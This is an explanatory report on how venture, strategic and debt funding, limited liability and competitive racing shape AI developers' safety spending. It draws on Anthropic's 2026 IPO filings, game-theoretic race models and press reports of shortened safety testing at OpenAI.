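# How investor funding affects AI developers' safety practices and legal responsibility

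## Where does the money for AI development come from, and what do investors get for it?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models rather than only building products on them. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes more computing equipment than most companies could buy with revenue from their own sales. Google and Meta can use profits from older businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such businesses, so they raised money from venture funds, large technology companies and lenders, and Anthropic has also sold shares to the public since November 2026. These backers all expect a return. Investors, developers and their critics disagree about whether that expectation weakens a developer's safety practice, meaning the steps it takes to find and reduce harm from its models, including testing, safeguards, staffing, delay and disclosure. They also disagree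 about who should pay when a model causes harm.

### How a venture fund works

Venture capital is money that a fund invests in young private companies in exchange for shares, expecting the gains from a few large successes to cover the losses from many failures. Most of the money comes from outside investors such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who promise a fixed sum at the start and hand it over as the fund's managers find companies to back. The managers commonly charge about 2 percent of the fund a year and keep about a fifth of the profits.

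A typical fund lasts around ten years, sometimes with a short extension, and by the end the managers have to turn its shares back into cash. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the fund waits for an "exit", in which either another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites industry figures for 2011 to 2023 showing that American startups took on average five to six years from their first venture investment to an acquisition, and five to eight years to an IPO. The managers also need some good exits to show before they can raise their next fund. A plan that would take fifteen years to pay off is therefore of little use to them, even if it is sound.

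Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies. Six fail and return nothing, three return their $10 million, and one returns 30 times the investment, or $300 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $330 million, but only $30 million of that came from the other nine companies, in which it invested $90 million. If the managers could rescue three of the six failures, so that each returned its $10 million, the fund would gain $30 million. It would gain the same amount if its one winner returned 33 times the investment instead of 30.

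This arithmetic affects what a fund wants from each company. Suppose a startup can choose between a safe plan, certain to triple the fund's $10 million, and a long shot with a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by fifty and otherwise losing it all. The long shot is worth $50 million on average and the safe plan $30 million. A fund with many holdings can go by the average, but a founder whose wealth is all in the one company might well prefer the safe plan. Weiss treats the reliance on rare, very large returns as the foundation of startup finance, because without it few investors could afford to back unproven companies.

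Funds also protect themselves against poor outcomes by holding preferred shares. These entitle the fund to a fixed amount, normally what it put in, before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The fund can also convert them to ordinary shares whenever that would pay more. For example, if a fund paid $10 million for a fifth of a company and a buyer later pays $15 million for all of it, the fund receives $10 million and the other shareholders divide $5 million. If the buyer pays $200 million instead, the fund converts its shares and receives $40 million.

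### Other investors and what they want

A strategic investor is a company that invests partly for business reasons, such as selling chips or cloud computing to the developer. Other motives, according to Weiss, include getting early access to technology and staff and evaluating a possible partner before making a larger commitment. A strategic investor has no fund deadline forcing it to sell, and it can benefit from a mediocre investment if the developer keeps buying its products. It may therefore be patient about the developer's profits but care a lot about how fast the developer grows.

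Employees are also investors in a sense, because startups often pay salaries below the market rate and make up the difference in shares. Staff usually cannot turn much of this stock into cash until the company is sold or goes public. When Anthropic was preparing to list, Fortune (2026) reported that a valuation of $1 trillion or more could make hundreds of its employees millionaires.

Lenders want interest and repayment on fixed dates. An ordinary lender gets nothing extra if the borrower becomes much more valuable, so it mainly cares whether the borrower can keep paying. Lenders to startups often ask for a right to buy shares as well, for the same reason that venture funds want large winners. The research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centers and chips that Anthropic uses. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged.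 The chip company Broadcom had conditionally agreed to support much of the roughly $35 billion of chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, so lenders were not relying on Anthropic alone.

Public shareholders buy shares through a stock exchange and can sell them on any trading day. Holding periods range from minutes to decades. Most shareholders know the company only through its published accounts and announcements, and its managers can see how the share price responds to each one.

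### Control rights and informal power

Investors bargain over control rights as well as money. These are the powers to appoint directors and to vote on or veto major decisions. According to Weiss, founders usually begin with full control of a startup and gradually lose it. The fund that leads a large investment round normally gets a board seat, and smaller investors may get an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. After several rounds, founders and investors often appoint equal numbers of directors, and someone acceptable to both sides breaks ties. Investors may later hold a majority of board seats, but long before that they can usually veto important steps such as raising more money.

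Investors want these powers because founders know far more than they do about an unproven technology, and a veto guards against self-dealing and honest mistakes. Investors can also misuse a veto, for instance by blocking a good offer from another fund because they want to lead the round themselves.

Investors also gain influence through staged financing, in which they pay in parts and the later parts depend on time or on conditions the company must meet. A startup that will run out of money next year has to care what its likely next investors think, whoever holds the votes today. Sometimes the conditions are explicit, as when OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024 reportedly depended on its removing a cap on investors' profits within two years.

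Weiss argues that formal rights can be a poor guide to who has power over an AI developer. Whoever controls the money, computing power or knowledge that the company needs can influence even directors with no financial stake in it, if those directors believe the company would otherwise fail. Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI by 2024, but its only role on the board was as a non-voting observer.

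### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's IPO involved every kind of investor described above. It also revealed the terms of their investments, because American securities law requires a company to publish a prospectus and its main contracts before it sells shares to the public.

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20, 2026, that it had closed its initial public offering. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who were selling, and $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a simultaneous private sale, which brought the total to $119.5 billion before costs. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites an estimate from the final prospectus that Anthropic would keep about $117 billion.

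Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, including shares it may have to issue in future. Counting only outstanding shares, the newsletter publisher Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated about $1.1 trillion in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. OpenAI, which is still private, had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

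Most of the seven private buyers sell to Anthropic, directly or through partners:

| Buyer | Shares bought | Other dealings with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud contract of about $121.3 billion; conditional financing |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips; up to $2.5 billion more in share purchases as Anthropic receives and installs them |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Chip lease of about $125.2 billion; loans of up to $42 billion |
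| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | At least $47.2 billion in payments due from Anthropic through June 2033 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Makes memory for AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Its parent TSMC manufactures chips |

Google owned about 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the sale, before counting the extra shares that the underwriters took up. The size of its cloud contract comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, a report on the filing of November 2. Google provides its financing in stages. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from the contracts Anthropic published in October that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner put the amount that Anthropic could still request at $20 billion before the share sale and $10 billion after it, because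 Google's purchase counted toward what it had already promised. Terms like these could matter for safety because a developer that holds back a product for more testing might also delay its own funding. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

Broadcom will lease Anthropic TPUs, specialized AI chips that Broadcom developed with Google. The rent is about $125.2 billion over five years, and Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion of it, about a third. According to Rijo, Broadcom makes the loan by accepting notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent, so Anthropic can never draw it as cash. Broadcom charges 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. At 9 percent, a debt grows by more than half in five years. Broadcom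 may also be able to convert the debt into shares, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's dual role as supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest. It also warned that certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once while restricting Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

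These suppliers have little say through their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting stock, while an independent trust elects most of the board and the founders control the general shareholder vote. Any influence the suppliers have comes from the contracts. As Zinner points out, the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

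Amazon took no part in the private sale, but its older investment shows how much an investor can gain. It held notes with a face value of $6.2 billion that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that at $83 a share, the notes were worth about $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times their face value.

Before its IPO, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash out of the $141 billion it had raised, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which used a filing with accounts up to June 30. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger reserves at that date. The share sale would bring Anthropic's reserves to about $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since June.

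Anthropic's commitments are much larger. By early November it had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, and leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of the power and data center agreements run for twenty years and include computing charges that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

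Only about $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 30, and Anthropic could pay that from its reserves. In the third quarter, the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that pace, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, and the full commitments would equal about thirteen years of revenue. Williams concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off. Anthropic would therefore have a strong reason to keep growing even if no investor asked it to.

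### Basic legal terms

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a customer uses the model to run a fraud, and a stranger loses her savings. The price the customer paid did not include her loss. The developer can ignore such losses unless the law or concern for its reputation gives it a reason to prevent them.

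Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If a court ordered a developer with $20 billion in assets to pay $50 billion in damages, the company would owe the full amount and would probably go bankrupt. Its shares might become worthless. The victims could not normally collect the remaining $30 billion from the shareholders, however much they had earned from the company in earlier years. Courts rarely make exceptions, and do so mostly when owners have abused the company's separate legal status.

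Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her loss by doing so. A well-known test, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A $1 million safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out has probably been negligent.

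Strict liability makes people and companies liable for harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care. Courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives. Suppose the safeguard in the last example cost $8 million instead of $1 million. Under Hand's test, a developer could reasonably do without it, and would owe nothing in negligence if the $500 million loss then happened. Under strict liability, it would owe the $500 million, though the victim would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the loss.

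Liability of either kind normally applies after someone has suffered harm. A development rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a model, report incidents or publish a safety plan. Road law uses both, so a driver can be fined for speeding on an empty road and sued for injuring someone. To write a good development rule, officials have to know in advance which precautions are worth requiring. Liability leaves that judgment to the developer at first, but a lawsuit helps only if the victim can identify who caused the harm and the defendant can pay.

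## Why might investors and competitors push a developer to spend too little on safety?

Economists would say that a developer spends too little on safety if another dollar spent on precautions would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, counting everyone's losses. This can happen even when the developer's managers are competent and well-meaning. Several mechanisms could cause it, and they apply to different kinds of harm.

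### Harm to outsiders and capped losses

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. Launching its next model now, without six more months of testing, would make it worth $110 billion but add a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cost outsiders $2 trillion, bankrupt the developer and leave its shares worthless. The expected harm to outsiders is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is twice the $10 billion gain. But the shares would still be worth 0.99 × $110 billion = $108.9 billion on average, so launching now would gain shareholders $8.9 billion.

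Part of the reason is that an accident can hurt people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Suppose an early launch would make a company's shares worth $110 billion, but with a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of harm. If the victims could not sue and customers stayed loyal, the accident would cost shareholders nothing, and the shares would be worth the full $110 billion. Even if a court was certain to order full compensation, limited liability would prevent victims from taking more than the company itself, so the risk would cost shareholders only 1 percent of $110 billion, or $1.1 billion. If shareholders owed the whole $2 trillion themselves, the risk would cost them $20 billion. They would then value the early launch at $90 billion and would rather wait. Legal reforms such as compulsory insurance try to narrow the gap between what shareholders stand to lose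 and the harm an accident would do.

With these figures, shareholders would expect to lose by launching only if the added risk exceeded 9 percent. At that level, the expected harm to outsiders would be about $180 billion. The cap makes no difference to smaller accidents. If this one cost outsiders $50 billion, the company could pay in full, so its shareholders would have to take the full amount into account.

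Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers would be in that position if they owed $20 billion, roughly the most insurers will cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay. Most AI startups probably could not, though Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money. Anthropic has since sold shares and could now pay from cash. Investors' money reduces this problem because victims have more to collect, but a $2 trillion accident would still cost more than Anthropic was worth at its IPO price.

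Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, concluded that competition distorts the leading developers' decisions more than the cap on their losses does. The argument rests partly on an intuition that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. That is plausible, but a $20 billion reserve would do little to change a developer's incentive to prevent an accident that cost a hundred times as much.

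### Diversified investors and the next funding round

Venture funds' willingness to make risky investments can add to the problem. If the early launch carried a 5 percent risk of bankruptcy, the shares would still be worth $104.5 billion on average. A fund with stakes in thirty companies would favor launching early, while a founder with nearly all her wealth in this one might refuse. The company is therefore likely to take more risk of bankruptcy when the fund has more say.

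The fund loses the same stake whether a company fails because nobody wanted its product or because the product caused a disaster. Its tolerance for failure does little harm in the first case but could do a lot in the second. The founder's caution protects outsiders only partly, because she is guarding her own wealth and has no more financial reason than the fund to consider the outsiders' $2 trillion.

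Startups that lose money have to raise more before their cash runs out. Suppose one has ten months of cash and an 80 percent chance of raising its next round. A three-month safety test would hold back its sales and cut that chance to 70 percent, but would remove a 2 percent risk of an accident that bankrupts the company. The startup's chance of surviving is about 78 percent (0.80 × 0.98) if it skips the test and 70 percent if it runs it, so managers who wanted only to keep the company alive would skip it.

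The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modeled this choice, and Trout applies their results to AI. In their model, a company that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident takes even less care than capped losses alone would cause it to take. If accidents are the main threat to its survival, it may take more care than is efficient, because its owners could lose future profits as well as current assets. Trout also cites studies of airlines and workplace injuries in which companies with low profit margins had worse safety records, though those companies may simply have had less money to spend.

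This pressure should ease as a developer builds up reserves. But managers of financially secure companies can also focus on the short term, since they tend to hold their jobs for a few years and report earnings every quarter. If an accident has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 92 percent chance that it won't happen during a manager's four years in the job, while precautions against it reduce profits every quarter.

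### First-mover gains and research that rivals can copy

A developer that releases a capable model first may win customers who later find it hard to switch, and may secure scarce chips, data and staff before its rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that safety work puts these gains at risk, because rivals can move ahead while a developer is testing. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Once every company has cut its testing, each is in roughly the same competitive position as before, but with a riskier product. They might all have preferred a slower race, but none of them could bring it about by slowing down alone.

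A price war leaves companies worse off than if they had cooperated, but antitrust law protects this competition because customers gain. Competition on speed can hurt the public as well as the companies if outsiders bear the extra risk.

The pressure to spend too little on safety depends on a real advantage in coming first. Companies that arrive later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. Some business scholars think late arrivals often do better overall. Askell and colleagues accepted that this might be true of AI, and presented their account as a pessimistic case with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They did not assume that the race would end, and a developer that has to stay slightly ahead indefinitely faces similar pressure.

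When developers can easily copy each other's work, being first is less of an advantage, but developers also have less reason to fund safety research. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behavior in models would cost $1 billion to develop and would save each of five developers $400 million in accident costs. Together they would save $2 billion, but no developer would pay for the method alone if the others could use the results for free.

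Trout expects underspending to be worst for exploratory research, where most of the spending comes before anyone knows whether the idea works. It is less of a problem for safety methods that also improve the product. For example, developers have put a great deal of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. There is little evidence from other industries on whether competition reduces this kind of spending. Trout found one study in which more concentrated industries did more to control pollution, and a later one that contradicted it.

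### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the argument about racing, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and when μ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

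Only the winner's safety level, s, affects whether a disaster happens. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

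Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and lowering safety makes disaster more likely if it does, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en. Safety falls as more teams join because each is less likely to win, so the extra risk of disaster if it wins matters less to its decision.

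If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take bigger risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the leader's advantage Δ over the second team determines the outcome. When the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ, which gives a payoff of s − Δ. Staying behind gives s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader cannot choose a higher safety level than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A leader with a narrow advantage therefore has to choose a low safety level to stay ahead, which makes its win dangerous.

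The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the winner out of five is rarely weak. The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and μ = e = 0.5,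 the risk is 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own.

These results depend on strong assumptions. One winner takes the whole prize, and there are no customers along the way who might leave a careless team. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. The only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. The developer in the early-launch example, by contrast, took too much risk even though it had no rivals. Harm to outsiders does not affect a team's choice in the model, because in a disaster each team loses only its own payoff. The percentages in the table show how the parts of the model interact, but they are not useful as forecasts.

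The rough financial counterpart of enmity between developers is how much a developer's owners would lose if a rival won. A fund with all its AI money in one developer would lose a lot. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would recover some of whatever it lost if Anthropic succeeded. Investors with stakes in several developers might therefore reduce the pressure to race, though they might also weaken competition on price and quality.

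Having more developers can add risk even if none of them cares about winning. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is about 23 percent.

### Would a shared catastrophe slow the race?

A large enough catastrophe would also ruin the developers and their investors. Theorists disagree about how much that risk would encourage both groups to slow down.

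*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence and finds that the loss from a shared catastrophe does not affect when each competitor chooses to move. Roughly, this is because a competitor that holds back will suffer just as much if its rival goes ahead and causes the disaster. The reasoning is strongest when the rival is sure to go ahead and would be about as dangerous.

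In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, which would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At levels in between, either can last, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other.

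Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms also bore some of society's losses. Restraint is also easier when firms give more weight to distant profits. A developer whose owners plan to sell within a few years might therefore be harder to restrain than one with long-term owners, unless buyers paid less for the shares because of the later danger.

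Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older race model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them another reason to cut corners. When firms choose repeatedly, each can respond when it sees a rival speed up, which makes speeding up less worthwhile. Real developers choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's setting is more realistic in this respect.

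Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their own joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest to each developer counting only its own share of the danger that its speed creates.

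Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that developers in the model would race that fast. The exercise shows how strong the attraction of the prize would have to be if real developers were racing for it, but it cannot show that they are. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the difference.

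Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that each developer races harder as the number of rivals grows. If all developers published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the common pace. Easy copying could therefore discourage both racing on capabilities and spending on safety research.

The size of the danger also matters in an older model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), in which teams race repeatedly and imitate whichever strategy earns more. When the final prize is large and unsafe development is twice as fast as safe development, unsafe teams take over unless their risk of disaster exceeds 83 percent. Between 50 and 83 percent, they take over even though all the teams would do better if everyone was safe. Below 50 percent, Han and colleagues count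 unsafe development as better for society too, but only because a disaster in their model wipes out the reckless team's winnings without harming outsiders. If a disaster did $2 trillion of damage to outsiders, even a 1 percent risk could be too high.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such games. Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and tended to choose unsafe development more when they were behind. This fits the prediction that weaker teams take bigger risks. However, the result is only weak evidence about how companies behave, because the participants did not have boards, lawyers or customers.

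### When competition raises safety spending

These models mostly leave out customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) studies a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a penalty. The provider can pay for extra safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for training that helps only itself.

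The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then choose their own safety spending and, after that, how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the part of the cost that does not depend on data, b sets the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, and β is how quickly extra data reduces that cost. The firm raises N to (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), unless the provider has already raised it further. Here λ is the price of data and A measures how much the firm's profit depends on its costs.

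Competition affects safety spending through A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and part of its gain is their loss. For three firms whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas make A about 1.67 times the value that would maximize the industry's combined profit. If β = 1, this makes each firm's safety level about 29 percent higher than it would be at that value. But more competition does not always mean more safety, because as firms join the market, each one sells less and has less reason of its own to invest.

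The provider, which corresponds to an AI developer, may invest too little in safety. Its safety training makes the model more valuable to every firm, but it has to bargain over the fees and captures only part of that value. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and captures half, its general training data carries over moderately well to particular tasks, and the firms also invest. It then chooses a quarter of the safety level that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately and has little reason to pay for training that also helps its competitors.

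Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data increases, and excludes catastrophic risk. It has only one provider, so there is no race between developers. Tsoy assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, though an extension with a liable provider gives similar results. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the firms may spend more than would maximize their combined profit but less than the public would want.

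### Market reasons to invest in safety

The most familiar reason for a developer to invest in safety is that customers will pay for a product they can rely on. Chatbots that invent facts are hard to use in banking or medicine, and Trout expects a developer that solved this problem to gain a large advantage. Developers will work on errors like these without being forced to. This incentive works well for frequent failures that hurt the customer, who will notice them and can switch to a competitor.

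Customer demand is a weaker incentive for safety when customers cannot judge the risk. As Askell and colleagues point out, airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and even a model's developer may not be able to predict how it will fail. A business that has used a model for two years without trouble has learned almost nothing about a failure that happens once in a thousand years. Customers may also have no interest in preventing harm to other people. For example, someone who uses a model to commit fraud would pay more for a version without safeguards.

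Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, but they have not generally abandoned testing. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. This example shows that a race can be compatible with careful testing, though the law has contributed a lot alongside market pressure.

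Investors also have a strong interest in avoiding accidents that could destroy the company. Suppose the developer in the early-launch example were worth $1.5 trillion, and launching early would still add $10 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of ruin. The shares would be worth 0.99 × $1,510 billion = $1,494.9 billion on average, so shareholders would lose about $5 billion by launching early. At that risk, they gain only if the launch adds more than about 1.01 percent to the company's value, so they would still favor a launch that added 10 percent, as it did for the smaller company.

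Shareholders have a financial reason to prevent accidents that harm outsiders as well as customers, provided that people can trace the accident to the developer and the damage is large enough to affect the company. That reason is weak for harms with many contributors, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online. It also stops growing once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, so shareholders have no more financial reason to prevent $20 trillion of damage than $2 trillion.

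Competitors would also bear some of the losses from an accident. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. Careful AI developers could likewise lose customers after a comparable AI accident. The careless developer has little reason to count those losses, but they give its rivals a reason to want it to be careful.

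Investors, managers and staff may want to avoid harm for its own sake. Askell and colleagues think this generally favors responsible development, and they treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make it true.

Long-term investors have more reason than short-term ones to worry about a company's reputation, future regulation and lawsuits that take years to arrive. Their concern helps prevent harms that would come to light while they still hold the shares, but it does much less to protect people who will be harmed decades later and have no way to penalize the company now.

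Unlike a venture fund with thirty startups, investors who own shares across the whole economy can lose money on their other holdings when one company has an accident. Suppose an index fund owns 5 percent of the $100 billion developer and 5 percent of every other listed company. Its share of the $8.9 billion gain from launching early is $445 million. If a quarter of the $2 trillion in damage, or $500 billion, fell on the other companies, the fund's share would be $25 billion. At a 1 percent chance of an accident, that is an expected loss of $250 million, so the fund would still gain from the launch. It would expect to lose only if those companies bore more than $890 billion of the damage, about 45 percent of the total.

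Deaths and injuries would affect the fund's returns only as far as they reduced the profits of companies it owned, so the argument best fits accidents that disrupt business widely, such as a failure of the power grid or the payments system. The fund would also need some influence over the developer, and Anthropic's public shareholders have little.

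## Have funding and competition changed what developers do about safety?

Critics of AI developers often claim that the companies have weakened their safety practices, that competition led them to do so, and that pressure from investors did too. Each claim needs different evidence. A shorter testing period suggests that practices have weakened, unless better methods made up for the lost time. To blame competition, critics would also need evidence that a rival's plans affected the decision, such as a launch date chosen to beat the rival's. To blame investors, they would need evidence such as a funding condition, a board vote or testimony from a manager who felt the pressure. Evidence about investors is the scarcest. Google offers a partial check on the role of investors, since it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic but can pay for its models from its own profits.

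### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, on May 13, 2024. Five months earlier, it had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy of testing frontier models for four dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not releasing any model that still rated above "medium" on any of them after safeguards. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, reported that staff had about a week to run these tests on GPT-4o. Their sources said the company's leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

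Seetharaman (2024), in the Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, put the testing time for GPT-4o at nine days and reported that it was rushed because executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on May 14. Her sources also said that an analysis finished after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's own safety report, published that August, rated GPT-4o just inside "medium" for persuasion, and the company's framework permitted release at that level.

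Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed insiders, but both reported that OpenAI squeezed the tests into a few days. The Google conference is fairly good evidence that competition played a part. Neither newspaper reported that an investor asked for an earlier launch. OpenAI was also running a new process under time pressure, so inexperience may have caused some of the trouble. Managers could also have believed that a short test was enough, because GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than its predecessor but not much more capable in most respects. Families who have since sued OpenAI over deaths they link to GPT-4o judge the episode much more harshly.

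In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI that is smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received close to that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His complaint supports the claim that OpenAI put products ahead of safety research, but it doesn't show how much of this was due to demand from customers and how much to pressure from investors.

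In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, released in April 2025, had less than a week. Eight people familiar with the work told the newspaper that competitive pressure was to blame.

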